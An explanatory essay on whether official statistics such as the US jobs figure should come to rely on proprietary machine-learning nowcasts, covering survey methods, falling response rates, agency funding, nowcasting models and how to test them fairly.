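# Should official statistics come to depend on proprietary machine learning nowcasts?

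## What is an official statistic, and what is a proprietary nowcast?

Official statistics are figures that a public body produces for everyone's use, under published methods and legal duties of independence. Examples include the monthly count of jobs, the consumer price index and the census. Central banks consult them before setting interest rates, and governments use them in budgets and benefit rules. Most are based on surveys, in which a statistical office questions a sample of employers, shops or households and scales up the answers.

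Surveys take time, and people who trade, lend or govern want figures sooner. A nowcast is an estimate of the present or very recent past, made before the full data for that period exist. Companies now own much of the fastest data for nowcasts. A payroll processor knows how many people its clients paid last week, and a price-tracking firm can collect prices from thousands of shop websites overnight. Data, code or a model are proprietary when a private party owns them and controls who may see or use them.

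How far could official figures for employment, inflation and public opinion come to depend on proprietary nowcasts? Official statisticians use models as well as counts, as the making of a single jobs figure shows, so the choice is not simply between counting and modelling.

### What makes a figure official

The UN General Assembly's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2014) is the nearest thing to an international definition of an official statistic. The UN's Statistical Commission first adopted its ten principles in 1994. The General Assembly resolution does not bind states as a treaty would, so enforcement depends on national law. Under Principle 1, agencies release their figures impartially, because citizens are entitled to public information. Principle 2 leaves the choice of methods to the agencies rather than to ministers, on "strictly professional considerations". Under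 Principle 3, agencies explain their sources, methods and procedures, and under Principle 7, the laws they work under are public.

US rules on equal access are specific. The Office of Management and Budget's *Statistical Policy Directive No. 3* (1985) governs the release of the most closely watched series, the principal federal economic indicators. Brookings' *Principal Federal Economic Indicators (PFEIs)* lists 36 of them at present. The responsible agency must publish each one itself, on a date fixed beforehand. One purpose of the directive is to stop anyone getting early information that could move markets, so hedge funds and the general public get the jobs number at the same moment, 8:30 on a Friday morning. Officials elsewhere in the executive branch may not comment on a figure until some time after its release. The Office of Management and Budget (2024) cut that wait from an hour to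 thirty minutes.

Agencies may still use private data. Principle 5 allows "all types of sources", and agencies are to choose among them by quality, timeliness, cost and the burden on respondents. Commercial data often do well on the last three, so most of the argument is about quality. The criteria don't include whether the supply will last, which mattered less when the sources being considered were an agency's own surveys and other government records.

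### One month's jobs figure

The US jobs figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency for data on work and prices. Each month its Current Employment Statistics (CES) survey collects payroll counts from about 119,000 businesses and government agencies with some 622,000 worksites, which together employ roughly 26 percent of everyone on a non-farm payroll, according to the Bureau's *Technical Notes for the CES National Benchmark*. For private industry, the Bureau draws a probability sample, in which every unit has a known chance of selection, from employers' unemployment insurance tax accounts. This lets statisticians calculate how much the sample is likely to differ from the whole. Their standard error for a one-month change in total jobs is about 74,000.

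Employers report the number of people on the payroll in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month. The Bureau then has 9 to 16 days to gather replies before it starts computing (Manning and Mance, two of its staff, in *Recent Developments in Current Employment Statistics*). Some firms' pay periods end too late for them to reply in time, so the first published value, called the first print, uses only part of the sample. The first print is a public nowcast by the definition above, because it is an estimate of the very recent past made before the full data exist.

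The arithmetic goes industry by industry, in small groups called cells. In each cell the Bureau takes last month's estimate and moves it forward by the growth of the firms that replied in both months:

$$E_t = E_{t-1}\times\frac{\sum_i w_i\,e_{i,t}}{\sum_i w_i\,e_{i,t-1}} + b_t$$

Here $E_t$ is this month's estimate for the cell, $e_{i,t}$ is employment at worksite $i$, $w_i$ is its weight, roughly the number of worksites it stands for, and $b_t$ is an allowance for firms opening and closing. In an invented cell of 100 employers, the Bureau has sampled two, so each has a weight of 50. One had 10 workers in both months, and the other went from 20 to 21. The weighted total rises from 1,500 to 1,550, or 3.3 percent. If last month's estimate was 1,480, this month's is about 1,529, and an allowance of 3 makes it 1,532. Each month's estimate builds on the one before, so small errors accumulate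 until data from outside the survey correct them.

March 2025 shows what happens to a figure after its first print.

| Published | Stage | Change in US jobs, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 April 2025 | First print | +228,000 |
| May 2025 | First monthly revision | +185,000 |
| 6 June 2025 | Second monthly revision | +120,000 |
| 11 February 2026 | Yearly benchmark | +67,000 |

The first value appeared in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly jobs report, *The Employment Situation* (2025). A revision is any later change to a published figure as more data arrive. According to the June issue, the two monthly revisions come from late replies and recalculated seasonal factors, and a monthly change had to reach about 136,000 jobs to be statistically significant. The March gain met that threshold in the April and May reports but not in the June report. The newest first estimate, a loss of 6,000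 jobs in November 2026 that PBS News reported in *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), is also too small to show whether employment rose or fell.

The last row of the table, unlike the others, comes from a benchmark, a slower, near-complete count used to correct a faster estimate. For jobs, the benchmark comes mainly from unemployment-insurance tax records, which cover almost every employer. Once a year the Bureau of Labor Statistics replaces its survey-based level for March with the level from those records. The Bureau's *The Employment Situation* (2026) lowered the seasonally adjusted level for March 2025 by 898,000, from 159.275 million to 158.377 million. The next correction, for March 2026, is provisionally 79,000 jobs downward, according to the Bureau's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026).

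The figure of +67,000 is still an estimate of what happened in March 2025. The tax records supply a new level for March, and the Bureau then spreads the correction evenly back over the previous eleven months. As Ryan Decker, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, stresses, a benchmark therefore adds little information about any single month's rise or fall (Decker (2026), in *Measuring Payroll Employment*). Most of the drop from 120,000 to 67,000 is March's share of a year's accumulated error, plus new seasonal factors. The tax records also contain mistakes, and the Bureau describes the benchmark revision as the difference between two separately derived estimates. Still, few statistics get a check this good. The unemployment rate, which comes from a survey of households, has no benchmark.

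Testing a nowcast against the past requires the right vintage, meaning the data exactly as they stood on a given date, before later revisions. A model fitted to the revised figure of +67,000 published in February 2026 has been fitted to a number nobody had in April 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics makes such tests possible by keeping on its website every value it has published for each month since May 2003.

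### The models inside the official figure

The Bureau already relies on several models to turn survey replies into a jobs figure. One is imputation, which fills in a missing value with an estimate based on other data. Firms that do not reply are left out of the ratio in the formula, which has the same effect as giving each of them the growth rate of the firms in its cell that did reply. The Bureau does this even for firms that did not reply because they had closed. The jobs imputed to closed firms stand in for jobs at newly opened firms, which the survey does not yet cover because a new employer takes at least a year to enter the sample.

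That substitution is rough, because new firms usually add more jobs than closing ones destroy. The birth-death model supplies the remainder, $b_t$. For most of its history, the model was a pure time-series forecast. The Bureau used about five years of tax records to calculate the substitution's error in each month, then projected the pattern forward. Decker calculates that the model has accounted for well over half of published private-sector job gains in recent years, and for more than 70 percent in the year to March 2025.

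Seasonal adjustment, which removes normal swings due to weather and holidays, is a third model, and it changes the figures most. The unadjusted count fell by 2.8 million jobs in January 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CES Birth-Death Model Frequently Asked Questions*, and a large fall comes every January. Statisticians remove the usual fall to produce the headline figure.

The official jobs report also relies on a model, so it would be inconsistent to object to a vendor's estimate merely because it comes from one. The better objection concerns who owns the model and who can inspect it. The Bureau describes its birth-death model in its handbook, posts the forecasts by sector each month and, after each benchmark, publishes what the forecasts should have been. Outsiders can use those numbers to work out how much of a revision came from the model. Decker did this for the 2025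 benchmark and found that the birth-death model caused 14 percent of the revision, so the survey itself was probably the main cause. Outsiders could not do the same for a model whose forecasts and inputs a company keeps private.

The model is open, but it has still been inaccurate. Model drift is a loss of accuracy when the world or the model's input data change after the model is fitted. The pandemic was a severe case, because five years of ordinary history were a poor guide to 2020. The Bureau altered the model from March 2020 to September 2021, and later disclosed that forecast errors had been persistent and fairly large since its 2020 benchmark. In February 2025 it recalculated seven months of 2024 with a version that took account of current survey replies, but said that the monthly schedule left no time to use that version routinely. A year later its staff were able to fit the new version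 into the schedule, and it became standard. Users could see when and why the Bureau took each of these steps, and could dispute them.

### Data, model, estimate

"Private data" is a loose phrase, because the data, the model that processes them, and the finished estimate can each be private. For example, ADP, an American payroll company, keeps its underlying records, which cover more than 26 million employees, closed to outsiders. Its model is partly open. ADP says that it reweights its clients to match the economy by traits such as industry and region, but how it builds the weights is "not completely clear", according to *Monthly Job Reports*, a review by the Richmond Fed, one of the regional banks of the US central bank. ADP publicly releases its finished estimate, the National Employment Report, every month.

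ADP's clients are a convenience sample, meaning whatever units happen to be in the data. ADP's sample and the Bureau's each cover about a fifth of private-sector jobs. The Bureau selects employers at random within groups defined by state, industry and size, while ADP's sample consists of firms that chose to buy its payroll services. Weights can correct for a surplus of large firms or of firms in one region, but not for whatever else leads a company to hire ADP, and no formula gives the size of the remaining error.

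Official statistics and proprietary nowcasts both rely on records the public cannot see. Principle 6 requires official agencies to keep individual replies confidential, so no outsider can recompute the jobs figure from the raw returns. But the agency's own statisticians can see every return, question a strange one and change the method when it fails. An agency that buys a finished number from a vendor gives up these abilities and can check the number only about as well as the public can.

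A closed model is harder to reconcile with the principles. An agency might satisfy a lenient reading of Principle 3 by publishing the vendor's general description of its method. Principle 2 is more difficult, because the vendor would decide when the method changes, with its own customers in mind. A closed estimate conflicts directly with equal access, because paying clients see it first or are the only ones who see it. For public opinion, the line between data and model can disappear. A language model can be told to reply as a person of a given description, and these "synthetic respondents" supply the answers that a survey would otherwise collect from people.

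### Four levels of dependence

An official figure can lean on private work to very different degrees:

- **Level 1: people read private figures alongside official ones.** An economist compares ADP's monthly number with the Bureau's.
- **Level 2: private data feed a public method.** A price office buys a supermarket chain's till records and puts them through its own published formula.
- **Level 3: a vendor's modelled estimate enters an official figure.** The Bureau drops its birth-death forecast and plugs in one that a payroll company sells.
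- **Level 4: a vendor's nowcast replaces the survey.** A government stops surveying employers and publishes the payroll company's number as the jobs figure.

The first describes current practice in the United States. The examples for levels 3 and 4 are hypothetical.

The answer to whether official statistics should come to depend on proprietary nowcasts differs by level, because the public stands to lose something different at each. At level 1, a bad private number misleads the people who trust it but leaves the official one untouched. At level 2, the agency still sees the records and decides what to do with them, and its main risk is that the supplier might stop delivering. From level 3 upward, the official figure can move for reasons the agency's staff cannot explain. Level 4 also removes the monthly survey that anyone could have used to check the vendor's figures. The tax-record benchmark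 would survive, but the first version of those records takes about two quarters to appear, so an error could last half a year before anyone had reason to suspect it. Restarting the survey would also be slow, because it needs trained staff and willing respondents. Lock-in occurs when leaving a supplier is so expensive that the supplier can dictate terms.

The boundary between levels 2 and 3 is less firm than it looks in the list. Companies seldom sell raw records. They clean them, drop odd cases and fill gaps, and each of those steps involves a model, however simple. For example, a payroll firm might deliver a file in which it has already estimated the figures for clients that reported late. Even if the contract calls the file data and the agency processes it with a public formula, the result still depends partly on the vendor's estimates. To know which level it is on, the agency would have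 to find out what the vendor did to the file.

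## Why are statistical agencies turning to private data and models?

Far fewer American employers and households answer government surveys than ten years ago, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics has less money and fewer staff to follow up with those who don't. These problems account for most of the interest in private data. Some of the interest would exist anyway, because a payroll company's records would be available sooner than survey results even if every employer replied.

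### Falling response rates

Response rates for the two surveys behind the monthly jobs report fell between October 2015 and September 2025, according to *Federal Statistics* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The rate for the employer survey, which supplies the monthly jobs figure, fell from 62 to 42 percent. The rate for the household survey, which the Census Bureau runs for the Bureau of Labor Statistics and which supplies the unemployment rate, fell from 87 to 69 percent. Both rates dropped sharply after the pandemic began and have not recovered.

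Fewer replies make an estimate less precise. Sampling error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of replies, so a fall in the response rate from 62 to 42 percent, with the same number of firms selected, raises it by about a fifth. The Bureau could restore the lost precision by selecting more firms.

A bigger sample does nothing, though, about nonresponse bias, the error that arises when the firms that reply differ from those that don't. If $r$ is the response rate, the growth rate among the firms that reply misses the growth rate of the whole sample by

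$$\text{bias}=(1-r)\,(\bar g_R-\bar g_N)$$

where $\bar g_R$ is average job growth at firms that reply and $\bar g_N$ is average growth at firms that do not. Suppose the firms that reply grow 0.1 percentage points a month faster than the silent ones. At a 62 percent response rate, the estimate comes out 0.038 points too high, which is about 60,000 jobs in an economy with 159 million. At 42 percent the same gap gives an error of 0.058 points, or about 92,000 jobs, more than the survey's standard error for a single month. The gap here is invented, and the sum treats all firms as the same size. The Bureau has not published the real gap.

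Every year, Bureau of Labor Statistics staff check for nonresponse bias by using the more complete job records behind the benchmark to compare the firms that replied with all the firms they selected. They don't publish the results because matching survey replies to those records is difficult, and they told GAO that users might draw the wrong conclusions. GAO recommended publishing at least a summary, the Bureau broadly agreed, and an outside contractor is working on a new study. For the household survey, Census and Bureau staff found that nonresponse had little effect on the unemployment rate, but GAO found no study covering the years since 2021.

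A survey with a 42 percent response rate is closer to a convenience sample, since the firms in it are the ones that chose to answer. The objection to ADP's client list is therefore weaker than it was in 2015. It still has some force, because the Bureau knows which firms it asked and can use government records to look up the firms that did not respond. A payroll company has no such records on firms that never became its clients.

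The Bureau has also lowered some of its own standards. In April 2025, it raised the smallest change in the unemployment rate that must be statistically significant from 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. Two of the users GAO interviewed pointed out that traders act on changes of 0.1. For its employer survey, the Bureau cut its target for the number of separate monthly estimates from 25,450 to 22,900 between fiscal 2020 and 2025, and missed the target in three of those six years. The survey no longer includes an estimate of how many people make breakfast cereal, for example, though officials attribute part of the loss of detail to the decline of manufacturing.

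In October 2023 the same problem led Britain's Office for National Statistics to suspend the estimates from its Labour Force Survey, the source of the UK unemployment rate, after the response rate had fallen to about 17 percent. The survey figures returned in February 2024 with new weights. In the meantime, the agency used growth rates from payroll tax records and counts of people claiming unemployment-related benefits. The government already held this data, so the agency did not need a vendor. The United States could not easily do the same, because its unemployment-insurance records come in quarterly, while British employers report to the tax office every time they pay their staff.

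### Budgets, staff and the 2025 shutdown

The Bureau of Labor Statistics received $698 million in fiscal 2024, according to the American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk*. *The Importance of the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics*, by COPAFS, a council of professional associations that use federal data, describes a decade of nearly flat funding. At 3 percent inflation, a flat budget loses about a quarter of its buying power in ten years. The Bureau has also faced increased costs just trying to maintain its response rates, according to the American Statistical Association's 2025 report.

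The Trump administration proposed cutting the Bureau's fiscal 2026 budget by about 8 percent (about $56 million), the Daily Herald reported in 2025. Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, told Congress that the data were still good enough to understand the economy, "but the direction of travel is concerning."

The Bureau has also lost a third of its senior leadership, and President Trump dismissed its commissioner in August 2025, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). Earlier in 2025, the Departments of Labor and Commerce abolished three committees of outside experts and data users that advised the Bureau. Officials told GAO that this left gaps, and that they had no plan to fill them because they lacked the resources. One of those committees had discussed changes to the birth-death model and would have been an obvious place to examine a vendor's model too.

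Then the federal government shut down for 43 days, from 1 October to 12 November 2025, the longest shutdown on record. The Bureau, which had released every jobs report on schedule for the previous six fiscal years, stopped collecting and publishing data. The September report, due on 3 October, came out on 20 November. Firms could report October's numbers late from their payroll records, but households keep no record of who was looking for work in a given week, so October 2025 has no unemployment rate. Most of that month's consumer prices are also missing.

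During the gap, much of the available data was private. Two weeks in, Fed governor Christopher Waller still thought the evidence was good enough to support cutting interest rates, but he cautioned in *Cutting rates in the face of conflicting data* (Waller, 2025) that private data are less informative on their own. Until then, his colleagues had been able to compare such data with official figures. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how far to trust a private series.

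### The case for private data

Payroll companies keep processing payrolls during a lapse in government funding, which is an advantage of using their data, but the more usual argument is speed. One of the users GAO interviewed gave the example of March 2020, when many businesses closed as the pandemic began. Most of the closures came after the 12th, too late for that month's survey, and the Bureau didn't publish its next count, for April, until May. A payroll company would have seen the closures within days.

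A former Federal Reserve staff member who spent part of the pandemic at the White House Council of Economic Advisers recalls in Advisor Perspectives how the team scrambled in spring 2020 for private alternatives to official statistics, including cellphone tower traffic, card transactions and records from payroll scheduling services. Rough, unrepresentative sources are good enough to detect a collapse as large as that spring's. Telling a month of 50,000 new jobs from a month of none is much harder, and most months are closer to that case.

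Private files are also big. ADP's could in principle support figures for small industries and places that the Bureau has stopped publishing. The quality of those figures would depend on who ADP's clients are, and errors that average out nationally may not do so in an industry where ADP has few customers.

Private data could also reduce the burden on survey respondents, though this argument gets less attention than speed or detail. The Bureau asks selected employers to report every month by phone or through a website, and more than half don't. If they don't respond because they are tired of answering surveys, it makes sense to ask them less. A payroll company could send one file covering thousands of clients, with no work for any of them.

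Agencies could also get faster data without depending on private owners, by improving the employment reports that firms already owe to government. The US Chamber of Commerce Foundation, the charitable arm of the country's largest business lobby, leads a project to standardise and automate these reports. The Bureau and two states took part in its pilot. Two of GAO's users thought that better state unemployment-insurance systems could give the Bureau data from far more employers almost in real time. Officials don't expect the project to replace the employer survey.

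Users were less unhappy with the jobs report than its response rates might suggest. GAO spoke to 14 of them, including former commissioners, bankers, policy advisers and researchers. All 14 said the report met users' needs and came out soon enough, and 12 called its accuracy acceptable. The other two took no position on accuracy, citing low response, imprecise estimates and the size of revisions. Most of the 14 did find the occasional large revision a problem, and one said big monthly revisions had led their institution to use three-month averages and consult private sources. Two suggested that payroll companies' data could supplement the survey. GAO picked these people for their range of views, so the counts are weak evidence about users in general.

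### Who proposes what

In August 2026, the Senate voted 51 to 47 to confirm Brett Matsumoto, an economist who joined the Bureau of Labor Statistics in 2015, as its commissioner (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, Reuters). At the confirmation hearing in June, Matsumoto warned that falling response rates threaten any statistical system built on surveys (Matsumoto, 2026, *Opening Statement of Brett Matsumoto*). Matsumoto's stated priority was to slow that decline while researching alternative sources that could "supplement or replace traditional survey data."

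In the statement to the Senate, "replace" could mean either level 2 or level 4 dependence. Matsumoto's work at the Bureau included a project to replace traditionally collected prices with insurance claims data in the medical price indexes. If the Bureau runs such claims through its own published formula, that is level 2, because the survey is dropped but the method stays public. Replacing the employer survey with a payroll company's finished estimate would be level 4. Matsumoto also promised, however, that career staff would approve any change to data or methods, and that the Bureau would announce it in advance with the supporting research.

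Career staff may be hard to persuade. Eight days before the hearing, GAO reported that Bureau and Census officials generally did not think it effective or feasible to put alternative data directly into the jobs report. They objected that most government records arrive too late for a monthly figure, contain errors and define jobs differently from the survey. Private payroll data have other problems. They cost money, companies don't collect them for statistical use, and the supplier might go out of business.

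The Federal Reserve, which uses these statistics, is conducting its own review. Kevin Warsh, who became its chairman in 2026, set up five task forces that June, one of them on data. Raj Chetty, a Harvard economist known for research with very large data sets, is one of the data group's three leaders (Rugaber, 2026, *Andreessen, Chetty among leaders of Fed's new task forces evaluating operations*). Reuters reported in July 2026 that Warsh had argued for using more "real-time" data in interest-rate decisions and hoped for recommendations by the end of the year. The data group does not appear to have published any findings yet. Whatever it recommends, the Fed can only choose which numbers its own officials read (level 1), because the Bureau decides what goes into the jobs figure.

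### The case for funding the surveys

Many economists think the surveys are failing because governments have underfunded them, and that the remedy is more funding. The Economic Policy Institute's *Consequences of austerity*, a September 2026 article from a left-leaning think tank, blames some 15 years of underinvestment, which it argues the Trump administration has made worse. It accepts that response rates were already falling, but expects the labour market to become harder to assess unless funding rises and the surveys change. Brookings (2026) describes the statistical agencies as in a "state of crisis" after staff reductions and budget cuts.

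More money would clearly solve some problems. The Bureau and the Census Bureau plan to let households answer online from 2027, which should lower costs and might raise response rates. But officials told GAO that tight funding, staff losses and the shutdown had limited their field tests and could delay the full launch. Research also supports paying people to take part. The Bureau says it hasn't published its work on nonresponse bias because it lacks the resources.

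It is less clear that money would bring the respondents back. Several of GAO's users saw the decline as part of a wider one affecting all kinds of surveys. Making response mandatory hasn't obviously helped either. Some states require employers to answer the jobs survey, but Bureau officials said that response there is not noticeably higher, perhaps because the states don't enforce the rule. Response rates look unlikely to return to their 2015 levels at any plausible budget. The stronger argument for funding is that a survey with a mediocre response rate is still worth having, for its own sake and as a check on everything else.

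In an open letter of August 2025, which the UCLA Faculty Association (2025) reposted, economists welcomed partnerships with private firms but called private data "a complement to, not a substitute for, public statistics." They wanted agencies to build new methods while continuing the old series, so that statisticians could test the new against the old. Agencies would have to pay for both at first. That is hard for an agency that turns to private data because it can't afford its survey, and it may have to switch before it knows how well the replacement works.

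The household survey most deserves any new money. A payroll company can produce an alternative to the employer survey's job count, but it cannot calculate an unemployment rate from its records. Those records list people who have jobs, and a person counts as unemployed only if they have no job and are looking for one.

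## How does a nowcast turn early data into an estimate?

A payroll company's records cover its own clients, while the official jobs figure covers every employer. To estimate the official figure, a nowcaster works out how the two have moved together in the past and applies that relationship to the newest records. Most methods work this way, so they need a history of official figures. Central banks have documented their methods best, usually for gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces.

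### The bridge equation

The simplest method is a regression of the official figure on one early indicator:

$$y_t=\alpha+\beta x_t+\varepsilon_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the official figure for period $t$, $x_t$ is the indicator, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the part of the official figure that the indicator doesn't explain. The nowcaster estimates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from past periods when both numbers are available, then puts in the newest $x$. In an invented example, the indicator is a monthly business survey with an index centred on 50. In past data, there were 50,000 new jobs in months when the index was at 50, and 25,000 more for each point above that. An index of 52 gives a nowcast of 100,000 jobs.

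Indicators usually come out more often than the figure they help to predict. GDP is quarterly, while retail sales are monthly and some private data are weekly or daily. A bridge model first combines the frequent values into one quarterly value, usually with weights that the modeller chooses beforehand, as *Nowcasting using regression on signatures* (2023) explains. A related method, mixed data sampling (MIDAS), links the frequent values directly to the quarterly figure. *When are Google data useful to nowcast GDP?* (2020) sets out thirteen equations, one for each week of the quarter, so that each week's nowcast uses only the data available by then.

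The best-known bridge model is *GDPNow* (2026), from the Atlanta Fed, another regional branch of the US central bank. It splits GDP into 13 components, such as home building and inventories. It forecasts each one from the monthly data that the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the agency responsible for GDP, will use. It then adds them up in much the way the agency does. Nobody adjusts the result by hand, and the code stays fixed until the quarter's first official estimate is out. Between 2011 and mid-2025, the last nowcast before that estimate missed it by an average of 0.77 percentage points. The Atlanta Fed does not share its code, but it publishes the raw data and the model's parameters in a spreadsheet, which are probably more useful to an outsider than the code alone.

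### The dynamic factor model

In the middle of a quarter, some series are available up to last month and others stop two months earlier. Statisticians call this the ragged edge. A dynamic factor model deals with it by assuming that a few hidden forces drive all the series at once:

$$y_t=\Lambda f_t+e_t,\qquad f_t=A f_{t-1}+u_t$$

Now $y_t$ is a list of indicators, and $f_t$ holds the hidden factors. The table $\Lambda$ shows how strongly each indicator responds to each factor, $A$ describes how the factors carry over from one month to the next, and $e_t$ and $u_t$ are errors. A classic small version, which *Nonlinear Dynamic Factor Analysis With a Transformer Network* (2026) uses as a benchmark for a neural network, has one factor and four series: production, sales, income and hours worked. If all four fall together, the estimated factor falls, but if only sales fall, the model attributes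 most of the drop to the error for sales. The model can then use the estimated factor to fill in a series whose latest month is missing. The Atlanta Fed uses a factor this way to complete the monthly data for its bridge equations.

The New York Fed's Staff Nowcast uses a factor model throughout. *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023) lists 35 series and five factors, including one that affects every series and others for business surveys, the labour market and prices. One of the 35 series is ADP's payroll estimate, so a central bank's nowcast already draws on a private model, although no official statistic depends on the result. *A dynamic factor model approach to incorporate Big Data* (2019) comes closer to official figures by condensing Google search data into a few factors and linking them to a model for estimating unemployment. This is level 2 dependence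 because Google owns the search data but the method is public.

### One update

The Kalman filter revises the factors, and with them the nowcast, each time a release arrives. It compares the release with the model's prediction. Forecasters call the difference the "news", and the nowcast changes by the news multiplied by a weight. The filter skips any series that has not come out yet.

Suppose the business survey above has produced a nowcast of 100,000 jobs, with a standard deviation of 60,000 around the true change. Then a payroll company reports a gain of 40,000, and its figure has a standard deviation of 80,000. In thousands of jobs, the weight, the new estimate and the new standard deviation are

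$$K=\frac{60^2}{60^2+80^2}=0.36,\qquad 100+0.36\,(40-100)=78.4,\qquad 60\sqrt{1-0.36}=48$$

The estimate drops to about 78,000 jobs, with a standard deviation of 48,000. It is a weighted average of the earlier nowcast (64 percent) and the payroll figure (36 percent), with weights inversely proportional to their variances. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that jobs actually fell stays at about 5 percent, because the lower estimate raises it about as much as the smaller standard deviation reduces it.

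The weight depends only on the two standard deviations, which someone has to estimate from each source's past errors. If the payroll company's true standard deviation were 120,000, its weight would be 0.20 and the estimate would be 88,000.

The calculation also assumes that the two sources make unrelated errors, which is often doubtful. A business survey and a payroll company might miss the same new firms. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the true standard deviation after the update would be about 58,000, only slightly smaller than before the payroll figure arrived, but the formula would still give 48,000. The simplest factor models have a similar problem. They assume that the parts of each series the factors leave unexplained are unrelated to one another, as *sparseDFM* (2023) states.

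### Machine learning

Bridge equations and standard factor models assume straight-line relationships and use a fairly short list of inputs. Machine learning relaxes one or both of these limits.

Penalised regression keeps the straight lines but allows many more inputs. In one common version, the lasso, the modeller chooses the coefficients that minimise

$$\sum_t\Big(y_t-\sum_j\beta_j x_{j,t}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|$$

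The second term penalizes every nonzero coefficient, so weak indicators drop out. This suits mixed-frequency data, where each week of each indicator can become a separate input. It also suits economic data because the history is short. In *Opening the Black Box*, Attolico (2025) nowcasts Singapore's GDP from about 70 variables, with quarterly data from 1990, so only 108 quarters precede the test period that begins in 2017. An ordinary regression with 70 inputs and 108 observations would mostly fit noise.

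Tree ensembles do not assume linear relationships. A single tree sorts past periods into groups by yes-or-no questions, such as whether factory orders fell, and predicts the average outcome of the current period's group. A random forest averages hundreds of trees, each grown on a random part of the data. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors that remain. Trees can pick up thresholds, such as a fall in orders that only matters when credit is tight. But a random forest predicts an average of past outcomes, so it can never forecast a quarter worse than the worst in its data.

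Neural networks pass the inputs through layers of weighted sums and nonlinear functions. They can fit almost any shape of relationship, but they have many more parameters to estimate. Unlike the other methods, a large language model is usually not fitted to the official series. Its developers train it on an enormous body of text, and a forecaster then asks it for a number, with or without web search. It can use news reports and central-bank minutes, which a regression cannot use directly.

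The best method depends on the data. According to *Explainable Machine Learning for Macroeconomic and Financial Nowcasting* (2025), factor models remain competitive when one stable common movement dominates the data and a central problem is the ragged edge, the gaps left when some series are published later than others. Machine learning adds more when thresholds and frequent regime changes matter.

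### What makes a test fair

A fair test reconstructs what a forecaster could have known. For each past date, the tester takes the latest vintage published by then, refits the model on that data alone, produces a nowcast, and moves on to the next date. Agyekum and Obese (2026), in *Forecasting in the Fog*, write the rule as

$$y_t^{\,\text{asof}(\tau)}=y_t^{(v^*)},\qquad v^*=\text{the newest vintage published on or before }\tau$$

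How much a nowcast has to correct early data depends on the series. By one count, monthly payroll figures since 2000 have been revised an average of 12.9 times each, while consumer price figures have been revised about five times, nearly always by tiny amounts.

The tester must also choose which official value counts as the right answer. For the first quarter of 2023, the last New York Fed nowcast was 1.9 percent. The first official estimate was 1.1 percent and the third was 2.0 percent, so the nowcast was either 0.8 points out or almost exactly right. Averages can go the other way. In the New York Fed's tests on quarters before the pandemic, the typical error was about 1.1 points against the first estimate and 1.4 against the third. (Typical error here is the root mean squared error: square the misses, average them and take the square root.)

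For jobs, the survey's standard error of about 74,000 limits how accurately anyone can predict the first print. A nowcast with a standard deviation of 48,000 around the true change would typically miss the first print by $\sqrt{48^2+74^2} \approx 88$ thousand jobs, even if nothing were wrong with it. A trader predicting the Bureau's Friday release should score a nowcast against the first print, while an agency considering whether to replace its survey should care more about the later, benchmarked values.

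The nowcast then needs to be compared with a benchmark, usually a random walk, which repeats the latest known value. This benchmark is hard to beat in calm periods, so even a model with a very small error may be no more accurate than last month's number.

Testing a nowcast on revised data, instead of the data available at the time, affects its measured accuracy less than one might expect, at least for ordinary statistical models. GDPNow's root mean squared error was 1.15 percentage points in a test on revised data for 2000 to 2013 and 1.17 in its real-time record from 2011 to 2025, though the periods differ. Agyekum and Obese ran eight models on real-time and revised US data and found mostly small, statistically insignificant differences in accuracy.

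Agyekum and Obese found one large difference in how a model worked. A random forest fitted to revised data relied heavily on the PCE price index, the Federal Reserve's preferred inflation measure, with an importance score of 0.778. Fitted to real-time data, the same model hardly used it (0.039). They attribute this largely to hindsight, but there may be a simpler explanation. Their data show revisions of up to 11 percentage points in yearly PCE inflation, which is far too large to be real. Statistical agencies periodically reset the year in which an index equals 100, and dividing a value on the new base by one on the old base produces a false jump in prices. If that happened, some of the real-time PCE data were wrong, and it was correct for the model to give the series little weight.

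### Machine learning against simple models

Attolico's results are among the most favourable to machine learning. Over 26 quarters, from the start of 2017 to the middle of 2023, Attolico tested penalised regressions, neural networks and models that first compress the inputs into a few components. Their nowcast errors were typically 40 to 60 percent smaller than those of a random walk, a regression on the last three quarters and a dynamic factor model. Combining the best models cut errors further, and Attolico reports that the gains held up through crises. But 26 quarters is a short test, and the pandemic probably inflates the gains over the random walk, which predicts another collapse in the quarter of the rebound.

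Attolico does not list tree ensembles among the methods that consistently perform best. However, *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) reports, in a summary of earlier work, that they outperformed both factor models and penalised regressions on Dutch data. An agency could not safely choose a method just because it performed best in another country.

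Machine learning did much less well for US inflation. Agyekum and Obese compared four simple models with four machine-learning ones, making more than 200 forecasts at each horizon. Three months ahead, the random walk remained competitive and machine learning had no significant advantage. Only gradient boosting had consistent skill at six and twelve months, and its advantage over a simple regression on inflation and unemployment was statistically weak ($p=0.097$ at six months). These are forecasts rather than nowcasts, so they are better evidence about the models than about how well anyone can estimate the current month.

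Early estimates would be most valuable at turning points, where simple models have done badly. The New York Fed suspended its original nowcast in September 2021 because the pandemic's swings had made the model too hard to estimate. When its economists relaunched it in 2023, they worked out what the new version would have shown in earlier quarters. The table gives the last nowcast before each quarter's first official estimate, with growth at an annual rate.

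| Quarter | Reconstructed nowcast | First official estimate | Third official estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2020 | 0.6% | −4.8% | −5.0% |
| Q2 2020 | −36.4% | −32.9% | −31.4% |
| Q3 2020 | 24.9% | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| Q1 2022 | 4.1% | −1.4% | −1.6% |
| Q2 2022 | 1.9% | −0.9% | −0.6% |

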